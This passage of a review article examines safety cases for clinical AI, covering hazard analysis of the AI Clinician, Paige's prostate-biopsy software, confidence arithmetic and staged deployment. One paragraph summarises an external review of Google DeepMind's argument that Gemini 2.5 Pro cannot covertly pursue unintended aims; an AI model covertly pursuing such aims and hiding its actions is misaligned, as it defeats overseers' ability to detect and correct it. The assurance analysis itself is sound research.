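- **D.** The patient has normal blood pressure, has already accumulated a lot of fluid, and gets the maximum dose of more.

To find these situations in old records, the researchers wrote a numerical rule for each. The rules used *mean arterial pressure*, the average pressure over a heartbeat, and *central venous pressure*, which is measured in a large vein near the heart and gives a rough guide to how much fluid the patient had. Both are in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions, and contained 984,269 decision points.

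| Hazard | Patients at risk | Hazardous dose | Decision points at risk | Clinicians gave the hazardous dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
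| D | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

For each decision point, the researchers also worked out what the AI Clinician would have recommended and checked it against the same rules. They then compared the share of hazardous decisions by the AI, *p*(AI), with the share by the clinicians, *p*(human), using a *z*-test. With *N* decision points at risk and *p* as the average of the two shares, the test statistic is:

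*z* = [*p*(AI) − *p*(human)] ÷ √[2*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*]

A value far from zero means chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Doctors disagree on exactly when blood pressure becomes too low or too high, so the researchers repeated the test across a range of thresholds. The AI made hazardous recommendations less often than the clinicians for all four hazards, and the difference was statistically significant for all but hazard C, which had by far the fewest cases.

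The test treats every decision as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the results look more certain than they are. With 29,089 decision points for hazard A, though, a large difference would probably remain statistically significant after correcting for this.

It is harder to tell whether the clinicians' decisions were really unsafe. Festor and colleagues trained further models to see which patients tended to receive the hazardous doses. For hazard A, these patients were less severely ill, with less organ failure and lower lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors may have decided to tolerate low blood pressure in someone who was otherwise doing fairly well. Hazard A makes up about 70% of the clinicians' hazardous decisions in the table, so much of the comparison depends on cases where the doctor may have had a good reason.

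Patients with hazard B tended to be sicker. The researchers suggest that some had needed a high dose earlier and stayed on it by mistake. They also note that doctors deliberately raise the blood pressure of some patients with bleeding around the brain. The researchers tried to exclude patients who were no longer receiving active treatment, but some probably remained in the data. Doctors may decide to leave a dying patient's low blood pressure untreated, and the rules would count that as a hazard.

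The rule for hazard D has a different weakness. It relies on the charted fluid balance, so if the chart showed less than 10 litres, it would miss the visibly waterlogged patient Habli and colleagues had worried about.

### Retraining the AI Clinician

The original system learned only from whether patients survived. Festor and colleagues changed its reward to also subtract 30 points for every decision that matched one of the four hazards, a number they chose by trial and error. They then retrained the system on the same kind of records. They also estimated the *value* of each way of choosing doses, meaning its expected reward.

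| Who chose the dose | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decision points | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

(The clinicians' figures for the four separate hazards add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total here. Some decisions may have matched two hazards, or one of the numbers may be a misprint.)

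The retrained system made 12% fewer hazardous recommendations than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure. Its rate of hazardous recommendations was lower than the original's for three of the four hazards and not significantly different for the fourth.

The absolute change is small, from about 20 hazardous recommendations per 1,000 decision points to 19. The penalty makes the system less likely to recommend a hazardous dose but doesn't forbid it. A developer could instead add a rule outside the model that blocks the maximum dose of vasopressor whenever blood pressure is high. That would remove hazard B almost completely, but it would also block the dose for patients with a good reason to receive it. Hazard A is harder to prevent with a rule, because the rule would have to choose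 a treatment rather than stop one.

These counts also come from the training data. The researchers told the system which decisions to avoid in those records, then counted how often it avoided them in the same records. A test on new patients would be stronger, and AMLAS calls for one at the verification stage.

Festor and colleagues conclude that they improved safety without substantially harming performance, and that the usual trade-off between the two is "not really apparent here". The estimated values don't establish this. As the researchers explain, the retrained system's value was bound to fall because its score now includes the penalties, so the drop from 99.5 to 90 doesn't show whether patients would do worse. The values are also hard to believe as predictions, since 99.5 on the 2018 scale, where +100 meant survival, would mean that almost every patient with sepsis lived.

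They describe the work as the first successful attempt to define and test safety requirements for several hazards in a clinical system of this type, but also as "necessary but not sufficient". They did not examine whether the doses they called unsafe led to worse outcomes. They also left out AMLAS's data management and deployment testing, and they list other hazards that a finished system would need to address, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure.

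This was still an advance on the 2018 results because a clinician who disagrees with the definition of hazard B can propose a different threshold or an exception for patients with brain bleeding. She can do little if she disagrees with a single performance score.

No patient in the 2022 study received a dose because of the AI Clinician. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the next step, a plan to run the system on current patients' data at two NHS trusts while hiding its recommendations from the clinicians on duty. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a registry entry, reports that the researchers showed XP1's recommendations to off-duty clinicians. It also describes a further study in which the system would run in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. Another copy of the entry, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, gives a target of 64 participants and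 a planned finish in June 2023, but it was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. The 2025 simulation used invented advice, so it does not show how often the AI Clinician itself would recommend a dangerous dose.

### Paige's prostate software in an NHS hospital

Festor and colleagues worked on a research system that nobody had yet used for treatment. Jia and colleagues worked on a product at a much later stage, when regulators had already reviewed it and three NHS trusts were introducing it. This software, made by the New York company Paige, reads digital images of prostate biopsies. One module detects tissue that may be cancerous. Another estimates the *Gleason score*, which describes how aggressive a cancer looks under the microscope and in practice runs from 6 to 10.

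The FDA had authorised the detection module for use after a pathologist had made her own diagnosis, but it had not authorised the grading module. The British hospitals used both modules, and their pathologists could also consult the detection module while making a diagnosis. The FDA's decision therefore covered only part of the British use, even before anyone looked at a particular hospital.

Jia and colleagues began by mapping what happens to a biopsy. A laboratory stains thin slices of tissue and scans the slides, and the software analyses the images. The pathologist opens the images and can press a button to see the result. If the software has found suspicious tissue, she sees a marker on the most suspicious spot, a map of all the suspicious areas, and a Gleason score. She then combines the findings from all the slides into one diagnosis for the patient.

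The researchers applied SHARD's prompts to this map and found eight hazards. A team with clinical, AI and safety expertise rated the hazards based on its experience with the software rather than on measured frequencies.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk | Compared with the developer's hazard log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate | New control, same risk |
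| H2: software flags a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate | New control, same risk |
| H3: cancer found, but the marker is on benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor | Lower risk |
| H4: cancer found, but the map leaves out part of it | Low | Minor | Minor | More specific hazard |
| H5: cancer found, but the map includes benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate | More specific hazard |
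| H6: cancer found, but the map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor | More specific hazard |
| H7: Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | More specific hazard |
| H8: result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor | Unchanged |

The ratings depend heavily on how pathologists work. The team rated a late result as negligible because the pathologist can diagnose the biopsy without it. They also rated a misplaced marker as negligible because pathologists could see the map and rarely relied on the marker alone. In an earlier study, before the map existed, one pathologist had changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the marker pointed to a benign spot. Jia and colleagues write that the rating would have to change if pathologists came to rely on the marker more.

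### What only the deployment case revealed

The developer's log did not list four of the eight hazards, H4 to H7, separately, but had one general entry for wrong measurement or grading of cancer. H7 arises because the hospital uses the detection and grading modules together. H4, H5 and H6 concern the tissue map, which was in the British and European version of the software but not in the version the FDA had authorised.

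The developer could have listed these four hazards without visiting a hospital, because it knew that it was adding a map and that customers could use the two modules together. Jia and colleagues' conclusion that the deployment revealed new hazards that could not have been identified during development is therefore too strong for these four. The deployment team did describe them more precisely, which helps a pathologist who needs to know what to look for.

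One hospital did not want Paige's software to have patients' identities, so it removed them from the images before analysis and matched the results to the patients afterwards. This introduced a new risk, because a mistake in the matching could attach one man's result to another man's biopsy, causing a missed cancer or a false alarm even if the software had read both images correctly. The hospital's IT staff therefore built a control that generates a unique link for each patient's results. Jia and colleagues left the ratings for H1 and H2 unchanged because the control only offset the new risk.

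No test of Paige's accuracy could have found this problem, and the problem would not be the same elsewhere. Each of the three trusts connected the software differently. One exported images every day and uploaded them to the cloud. Before a second trust could rely on the first's safety case, the second trust's connections would need a new analysis.

In the diagram, the claim at the top is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of using the software. Below it are claims about missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect output and late results. The branch for missed cancers divides by cause:

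- The model fails to recognise cancer. The controls are the developer's testing, training for pathologists, instructions that the pathologist decides, and *immunohistochemistry*, an extra stain that helps to confirm whether cells are cancerous.
- The result belongs to another patient. The control is the unique link.

Every branch in the published diagram ends in a diamond, which marks a claim that still needed evidence from the hospital's safety team and the wider evaluation. The article therefore gives physicians a clear list of what must be true for the software to be safe, but not the results that would show whether it is. Two of its seven authors worked for Paige when they contributed, so the team knew the product in detail but also had an interest in a favourable result.

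### Checking the ratings against practice

A year later, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) provided some of the missing evidence in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. They studied 1,613 cases at the three trusts, 1,049 of them with help from the software. In one phase, pathologists completed 386 diagnoses before seeing the software's output. After seeing it, they changed 21 diagnoses (5.4%), and five of those changes could have affected the patient's treatment. One biopsy that the pathologist had intended to report as benign turned out to contain a low-grade cancer.

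The results also allow a rough check of the ratings for H1 and H2. Jia and colleagues had rated both as low probability, which they defined as "unlikely to happen, rare, remote".

| | Pathologist diagnosed first | Pathologist could see the output throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Benign cases that the software flagged | 22 of 65 | 13 of 127 |
| Cancerous or suspicious cases that it missed | 11 of 321 | 6 of 477 |

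Fifteen of the 17 missed cases had small clusters of abnormal cells, too few for a definite diagnosis of cancer. The ratings were for individual slides, and a case has about nine, so false alarms per slide would be less common than they appear in the table. But a hospital where the software flags a tenth or a third of benign cases might well raise H2 to medium, which would make it a major risk under the team's matrix. The hospital would then have to add controls or show that a false alarm does less harm than the team assumed. The study's reference diagnosis also came from pathologists who had seen the software's output or could have seen it, and it would not reveal a cancer that both they and the software had missed.

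Pathologists also ordered immunohistochemistry less often when they had the software, although the safety case relies on it to catch the software's mistakes. The share of cases in which they requested it fell from 39% to 24% at one trust, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. Browning and colleagues present this as a benefit, because many of the tests may have been unnecessary and the overall pattern of diagnoses did not change significantly. But it also means that the software and this safeguard are not independent. If the software wrongly clears a slide and the pathologist feels reassured, she may not order the stain that would have revealed the cancer.

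The case of the man with the low-grade cancer shows a similar effect. His pathologist had noticed the suspicious spot and considered ordering the stain, but knew that the software's reading would follow. The pathologist went first so that the diagnosis would be independent, but expecting a second reading had already influenced it.

### Explanations as evidence

Neither case includes much evidence about why a model gives the answers it does. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding this evidence to the documents that DCB0129 and DCB0160 already require. Many explainability techniques estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Festor and colleagues used one of them, SHAP, to find out which patients tended to receive hazardous doses.

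Gigiu sets five points at which a developer or hospital would supply such evidence:

1. When listing hazards, a summary of what the model relies on across all patients.
2. During testing, explanations of individual results, which clinicians compare with their own reasoning.
3. During clinical evaluation, evidence that clinicians can understand and use the explanations.
4. Before release, a summary linking these findings to the safety argument.
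5. After release, checks on whether the explanations have changed over time.

The summary of what the model relies on may be the most useful. If hospitals had seen from such a summary that the first Epic sepsis model depended on antibiotic orders, they could have listed late alerts as a hazard and asked how well the model performed before treatment began.

The proposal is conceptual and uses a simulated sepsis warning system as its example, so it does not show that hospitals using it would find more hazards. The explanations are also approximations. LIME, another of the techniques, builds a simpler model to approximate the original for cases similar to one patient's, and the simpler model can be wrong. Evidence for the third point may be hard to obtain. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians did not pay more attention to the explanations when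 the recommended dose was unsafe. A developer could reasonably use explanations to find hazards before release, but would need separate evidence before listing them as a control that helps physicians catch an unsafe dose.

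## What a safety case can and cannot establish before use

A good safety case lets hospital staff check what the developer assumed and which evidence supports each claim, as in the vancomycin example. It also shows staff which tasks they are responsible for, so neither the hospital nor the developer assumes that the other has dealt with a hazard.

Outsiders can use the same structure to attack the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers did this with Google DeepMind's published safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers never intended. One premise was that, to cause such harm, the model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. The reviewers replied that ordinary mistakes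 had caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They also found that the company had not defined "severe harm" or explained which of its staff would use the model.

The reviewers' own argument can be checked the same way. Their other main example, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, falls below their $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. But they could find the weak premise in the developer's safety case only because the developer had written it down and published it, and they praised the case as unusually explicit.

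### Whether a safety case gives knowledge

Kaas and Habli (2024) argue in *Assuring AI safety* that when someone says a system is safe and supports this with a good safety case, they are claiming to know that it is safe, not merely to believe it.

They separate facts from values. People make a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable when they set the safety requirements. After that, "this system is acceptably safe" is a factual claim that the system meets those requirements. Their main example is software that predicts when a patient in intensive care is ready to have a breathing tube removed. Two doctors could disagree about how many wrong predictions are tolerable but agree on how many the software made in a test.

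Kaas and Habli then ask what turns a belief in such a claim into knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but a belief can meet that definition by luck. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, repeats Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Alice sees that the clock reads two, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is justified and true, yet she doesn't seem to know the time. To exclude such cases, Kaas and Habli require the justification to come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as reading and understanding the results of safety tests.

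The knowledge a safety case provides is fallible because its evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. There may always be a *defeater*, a piece of information that would remove the justification. Kaas and Habli add that certainty is impossible with AI anyway, because a system can behave in ways its developers did not intend, its workings are opaque, and people use it in many different settings.

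Rushby, a computer scientist, is more cautious. He thinks only an omniscient being could know that a system is safe, and that people can at best have a well-justified belief that it is. He also thinks that requiring a "reliable process" does not solve the problem, because someone then has to say what makes a process reliable. This is a serious difficulty for clinical AI, because to show that safety cases are a reliable process, researchers would need to know how often systems with good safety cases turned out to be safe, and there is very little evidence of that kind.

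Whichever side of the dispute is right, a physician should ask what information would change her mind about the system and whether anyone has looked for it. She should also remember that "acceptably safe" means meeting requirements that someone else chose, so she could accept every step of the argument and still think the requirements too lax.

### When the setting changes

Kaas and Habli imagine that a hospital in Tokyo installs breathing-tube software trained on patients in London. The software might work just as well there, or it might systematically misjudge which patients are ready to have the tube removed. The London evidence is still good for London. The claim that the software is safe in Tokyo may be true, but nobody has justified it yet.

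The setting can also change around a system that stays where it is, which is harder to notice than a move to another country. Suppose a hospital uses the vancomycin software, whose safety case assumes that a pharmacist checks each dose, and then ends weekend pharmacy cover. The safety case on file stays the same, so a physician who read it last year sees no reason to change her mind. But she is now in Alice's position. The software may still be safe at weekends, but her reason for believing so no longer applies.

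If a hospital changes its rota after a clinical AI has been tested, the change can cast doubt on the developer's safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this "contextual doubt", meaning doubt from outside factors the developer cannot control. The developer can reduce it by stating which conditions must hold and who should check them. More testing before release would not help much, because those tests would take place before the rota changed.

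### An author who wants the case to succeed

The most obvious objection to safety cases is that the developer usually writes them and wants to sell the product. Even honest authors tend to notice and favour evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias). *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter way of writing safety cases, concedes that this bias is a natural concern because the people writing a safety case are "engaged in building a case to support the system".

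*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes basing the safety argument on hazard analysis, because engineers who analyse hazards set out to show that dangers exist. Similarly, Festor and colleagues defined four kinds of dangerous dose before counting how often the AI Clinician recommended them. This approach makes dangers harder to ignore, but whoever writes the safety case can still overrate the evidence that a control works.

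*Assurance 2.0* recommends that safety-case writers search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and record each one with its answer, much as they record hazards in a hazard log. They can also write a *counter-case*, which argues that the system is unsafe. Rushby separates doubts about the amount of evidence from doubts about whether the evidence supports the claim at all. If a developer tested the system on 300 patients instead of 3,000, the evidence is weaker, and more tests would strengthen it. If the developer tested a different version of the software from the one on sale, the results may be worthless however many patients they cover.

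Some engineers write a separate *confidence argument*, which explains why readers should trust the evidence and reasoning in the main safety argument. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes one such method, by Nair and colleagues. Separating the two arguments keeps the safety argument shorter and puts the doubts in one place. But the same bias can affect both if the same team writes them.

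Independent review deals with the conflict of interest more directly, but its main drawbacks are that it tends to come late and takes a lot of work. *Assurance 2.0* notes that outside reviewers usually arrive near the end, when changing the design is presumably most expensive. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work in total, and they still had no access to any hazard analysis behind the case. A large hospital might manage this for one important product, but a small clinic could not do it for every product it buys. A regulator or a group of hospitals could review a case once and share the result, although each hospital would still have to check its own setting.

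### Paperwork and hazards that nobody listed

A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise in producing documents that does little for safety. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this risk in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. They cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted the problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the result "paper safety".

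Requiring safety cases can lead to the box-ticking that British industries adopted them partly to avoid, which is awkward for their supporters. The nuclear industry adopted them first, in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Companies then had to explain how they would meet a goal set by the regulator, instead of complying with its detailed rules. But a requirement to have a safety case is also a rule to comply with, and a hospital can record that it has received the developer's report without anyone having read it.

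Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case starts with development and continues until the product is withdrawn. They criticise much of the work on the most capable general-purpose AI models for justifying a model only when it is ready for release, and for doing so by arguing that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

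Starting a safety case early does not guarantee that anyone takes it seriously. A hospital could get some idea by asking what the developer changed because of it. For example, the hospital that removed patients' identities before using Paige's prostate software could point to the unique link its staff built. If a developer can't name any changes, either the original design was excellent or nobody was using the safety case to improve it.

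Another objection is that a safety case covers only the hazards its authors thought of. A reader can spot a weak argument about a listed hazard, but nothing in the text shows that a hazard is missing. Rushby's answer is to include an explicit claim that the list is complete. The authors must then support that claim with evidence about which method they used to identify hazards, how carefully they applied it, and how well it has worked before.

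This shows readers how much depends on the list of hazards, though it does not find the missing hazard. For a new kind of clinical AI, there will be little evidence about how well the method has worked before. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) generally supports the use of safety cases, but reports the criticism that they can give a false sense of assurance because they are very difficult to write adequately or review effectively.

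### Whether safety cases make health care safer

The best reply to all these criticisms would be evidence that hospitals with safety cases harm fewer patients. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, who have spent years developing the method, acknowledge the critics' point that there is little robust evidence that it works as a regulatory approach. They say that organisations adopt safety cases because the approach looks sensible, though no one has conclusively shown that it works.

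The long record of safety cases in other industries is weaker evidence of their effectiveness than it appears. Kaas and Habli note that safety cases arrived together with more active safety management and a stronger safety culture, so later improvements cannot be attributed to safety cases alone. The Health Foundation describes safety cases as accepted best practice, which shows that experts value them but doesn't measure their effect.

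A good study of whether safety cases make patients safer would be hard to run. The English standards apply across the health service, so few similar hospitals without safety cases are available for comparison. Serious harm from any one product is rare, so a difference would be hard to detect. Developers who write careful safety cases may also write careful software, so any difference might not be due to the safety case. Researchers could more easily give several teams the same product with planted hazards, ask only some teams to write a safety case, and count the hazards each team found. This would test whether writing a safety case helps people notice hazards, but not whether it makes patients safer.

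### How doubt adds up

A safety case can also be weaker than any of its parts. Suppose the argument for the vancomycin software needs all five of these premises to be true:

1. The hazard analysis missed nothing serious.
2. The test records resemble the ward's patients.
3. The software always withholds a dose when the kidney result is too old.
4. The laboratory records the time of each result correctly.
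5. The ward uses the version that the developer tested.

A reviewer who is 95% confident in each premise may feel that the case is about 95% certain. If the premises are independent, her confidence that all five are true should be only 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they are not independent, the exact figure depends on how they are related, but it cannot be lower than 75%. Each premise contributes 5% of doubt, and the total is largest when the doubts never overlap:

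confidence in all the premises ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about each)

The figure could also be as high as 95%, if the premises would all fail together or not at all.

| Number of premises | 95% confidence in each: independent | 95% confidence in each: worst case | 99% confidence in each: independent | 99% confidence in each: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
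| 20 | 36% | 0% | 82% | 80% |

A confidence of 77% does not mean that there is a 23% chance of the software harming someone. If a premise is false, the argument fails, but the software might still be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that takes this into account. With *c* as the confidence in the argument, the overall risk is:

*c* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *c*) × (risk if it is wrong)

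Suppose the software causes a serious overdose in 1 of 10,000 patients if the argument is right and 1 of 100 if it is wrong. At 77% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 24 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. At 99% confidence, the risk falls to about 2 in 10,000. The developer would therefore gain far more by checking the doubtful premises than by making the software slightly more accurate.

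### Whether the numbers mean anything

The arithmetic is simple, but the 95% usually comes from someone's judgment. In NASA's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of these methods usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Rushby reports that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods and got implausible results from every one by altering its inventors' examples.

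In one example, a system is safe if its developers have controlled every hazard on a list and the list is complete. The inventors of the method assumed 90% confidence that the developers had controlled the listed hazards. Graydon and Holloway then varied the confidence that the list was complete. The last column of the table gives Bloomfield and Rushby's alternative, which multiplies the two confidence levels.

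| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety: criticised method | Confidence in safety: multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% |

The criticised method would allow a reviewer who was almost certain that the list was incomplete to be 86% confident that the system was safe. Multiplication avoids this. Bloomfield and Rushby say they would reject the argument in the last row before calculating anything, because they assign numbers only after checking that the logic is sound and every serious objection has an answer.

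They also no longer recommend multiplying or adding up doubts throughout a safety case. Both calculations give very low confidence for any large argument and mostly don't account for why it has several parts. For example, the vancomycin software's rule and the pharmacist's check might each be able to stop an overdose alone. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each, and thinks they would fail independently, should be 99.75% confident that at least one will work. If she treated both as necessary premises, she would get 90%. Their new method therefore calculates confidence according to how the parts support the conclusion.

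This answers Graydon and Holloway's examples, but it does not show that a reviewer who says "95%" is right 95% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the figures are subjective and cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster as a warning, because managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Verbal estimates have problems too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. The numbers seem most useful for comparing parts of an argument. A hospital that is 99% confident in the software's rule and 70% confident in the hazard list knows to examine the hazard list next, even if both figures are rough.

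### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Language models make most of these problems harder because developers build them without a particular clinical use in mind. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why older methods do not transfer easily. Aircraft software stays the same after certification, but a supplier may update a language model without the knowledge of those who built products on it. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Its behaviour also depends on how each product sets it up, as the tests with radiology questions showed.

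Habli, Hawkins and colleagues propose the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument to combine the different kinds of evidence. It has four parts, illustrated here with a tool like AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes.

| Part of the argument | What it covers | A question for the note-reviewing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Trade-offs between safety and values such as privacy and fairness | Is the benefit worth sending patients' notes to an outside company? |
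| System safety | Hazards and controls in the whole setting, including staff | Do clinicians act on red alerts? |
| Purpose-specific model | Data, requirements and tests for a model trained for one task | Does any added model, such as one that reads scans, work on local patients? |
| General-purpose model | Abilities, safeguards and outside testing of the underlying model | How often does GPT-4o invent a fact? |

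The structure makes it harder to present a good test result for the underlying model as proof of safety in a clinic, but it only organises evidence and does not supply any. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may be unable to complete the last row because it has not seen the training data or all the test results.

Lee and colleagues offer more detailed templates, based on a review of 112 studies. They sort the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases into types and show how to combine them for common problems. When there is no agreed right answer to test against, as with sepsis doses, the developer can argue by comparison, for instance that the system makes dangerous recommendations no more often than doctors do. Lee and colleagues warn that existing practice may never have been formally certified as safe, so "no worse than now" can be a low standard. Other templates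 state which changes, such as a model update, should require the developer to renew the evidence. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it is not yet clear how well the templates suit a hospital.

### Alignment plausibility

Some health products have no clinician to check each answer. People use chatbots for mental health support at home, and Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, propose a standard for such products and for language models in health care generally. *Alignment* here means that a system acts on the values its role requires. The developer would give a reasoned account of why the system should behave safely, at three levels modelled on how society supervises human therapists:

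- **Values.** Therapists have professional codes, so the developer would write down specific clinical values, such as gently challenging a distorted belief instead of agreeing with it.
- **Training.** Therapists learn to apply their codes in practice, so the developer would show how training builds these values into the model.
- **Oversight.** Therapists have supervisors, so the developer would watch for gradual harm, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot over many weeks.

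Williams and colleagues explain the proposal by comparing three ways to argue that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause harm, that outside controls would prevent harm, or that the system could cause harm but can be trusted not to. A therapy chatbot can give a harmful reply, so the first argument fails. Filters can block a dangerous message, but they are likely to miss harm that builds up over months of conversations that each look harmless. The developer therefore has to argue that the system can be trusted, which is the hardest of the three arguments to support.

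The name comes from biological plausibility, the expectation that the developer of a health product can explain how it works in the body. A drug with a convincing mechanism can still fail in trials, so Williams and colleagues also ask for evidence, before and after release, that the system follows its stated values in practice. The claim would apply to a particular product, use and group of patients, not to the underlying model in general.

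Williams and colleagues admit that the science needed to check such an account is immature. Biologists can test a proposed mechanism against established physiology, but researchers have few reliable ways to measure whether training has given a model the intended values. Williams and colleagues see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, because developers would then have to produce better methods. That may work, but until those methods exist, a regulator would have trouble judging whether an account is sound or only well written. Developers would also choose their own measures, which leaves room for the paper safety that Feakins and colleagues describe.

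In an example about a hypothetical product, TheraGPT, Williams and colleagues treat all three levels as necessary for trust, and together as sufficient. A reviewer who was 95% confident in each level, and thought them independent, would be only 86% confident in all three. Current methods can hardly justify 95% confidence in any of them.

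## How confidence can be built in stages after release

Many of the doubts that a safety case leaves open are about how the system will work in a particular hospital, so the hospital can settle them only by testing the system on site. It can start in conditions where the system's mistakes cannot reach a patient, then gradually relax the restrictions as evidence comes in.

| Stage | Doubt it can remove | Doubt that remains | Main cost to the hospital |
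|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Whether the system works with the hospital's live data | How clinicians will respond to it | Connecting the software, and waiting for any benefit |
| Local validation | How accurate it is on local patients | Rare errors and small groups of patients | Clinicians' time to establish the right answers |
| Supervised use with limits | How clinicians use the advice while someone checks | What they will do once the checks end | Doing part of the work twice |
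| Wider use | Whether results hold on other wards and shifts | Whether they will last | Training and support, with more patients exposed |
| Monitoring with a stopping rule | Whether performance has fallen sharply | Harm that nobody notices or records | Permanent staff time, and a way to work without the system |

### From a silent trial to routine use

A *silent trial* runs a system on current patients' data while hiding its output from those treating them. A silent trial of the vancomycin software would show the hospital how often kidney results arrive too late and whether the software matches each recommendation to the right patient. Stored records can hide both problems, because staff have usually completed and corrected them before anyone tests the software on them.

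In a silent trial, the clinicians treating the patients don't see the system's advice, so the trial provides no evidence about how they would rely on it. It also can't show whether patients would have done better on the recommended dose. The hospital should decide beforehand what a reviewer must do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger. If the reviewer warns the ward, the trial is no longer silent for that patient, but withholding the warning would be hard to defend.

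Local validation compares the system's output with the correct answers for the hospital's own patients, and it can use the cases from the silent trial. It also lets the hospital choose its own alert threshold, which mattered for Epic's sepsis model. If two physicians each spend five minutes on each of 500 cases, the review takes about 83 hours of their combined time, but 500 cases are too few to rule out rare errors.

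In supervised use, clinicians see the output but somebody else checks it, as radiologists did with every X-ray in the Singapore clinic. A hospital might allow the vancomycin software on two wards, on weekdays, with a pharmacist reviewing each dose. This stage is the first chance to measure reliance. For a sample of patients, physicians could record their own dose before seeing the software's, and the hospital could calculate their adoption and resistance rates. But physicians may behave differently when they know someone is checking, so the rates could change when the pharmacist stops.

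If the hospital then extends the software to other wards, it can learn more by choosing their order at random. It can then compare wards that have started with those still waiting, which a simple before-and-after count would not allow.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use, and it needs a *stopping rule* that sets in advance which results will lead the hospital to suspend the system. For example, a hospital that expects serious errors in 1% of recommendations might have its physicians check 200 randomly chosen recommendations each month, and suspend the system if they find six or more serious errors.

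| True rate of serious errors | Chance of suspension in a given month |
|---|---|
| 1%, as expected | 1.6% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 4% | 81% |

The rule would usually catch a fourfold rise within a month, but would take nearly five months on average to catch a doubling. A lower limit would catch a doubling sooner but would also suspend a sound system more often. Even with a limit of six, there is an 18% chance of at least one needless suspension in a year. The hospital would also want a separate rule for a single catastrophic error, so that it could act before the count reached six.

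### The AI Airlock's second phase

Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, has examined several of these problems in the AI Airlock, a *regulatory sandbox* in which a regulator and developers explore how the rules work for real products. The programme's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), 51 developers applied and the agency chose seven products.

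| Product | What it does | How the Airlock examined it |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes from recorded consultations | Testing and workshop |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises patients' records for discharge | Testing and workshop |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses images of tissue for cancer | Testing and workshop |
| Octopath | Analyses images of tissue for cancer | Workshop only |
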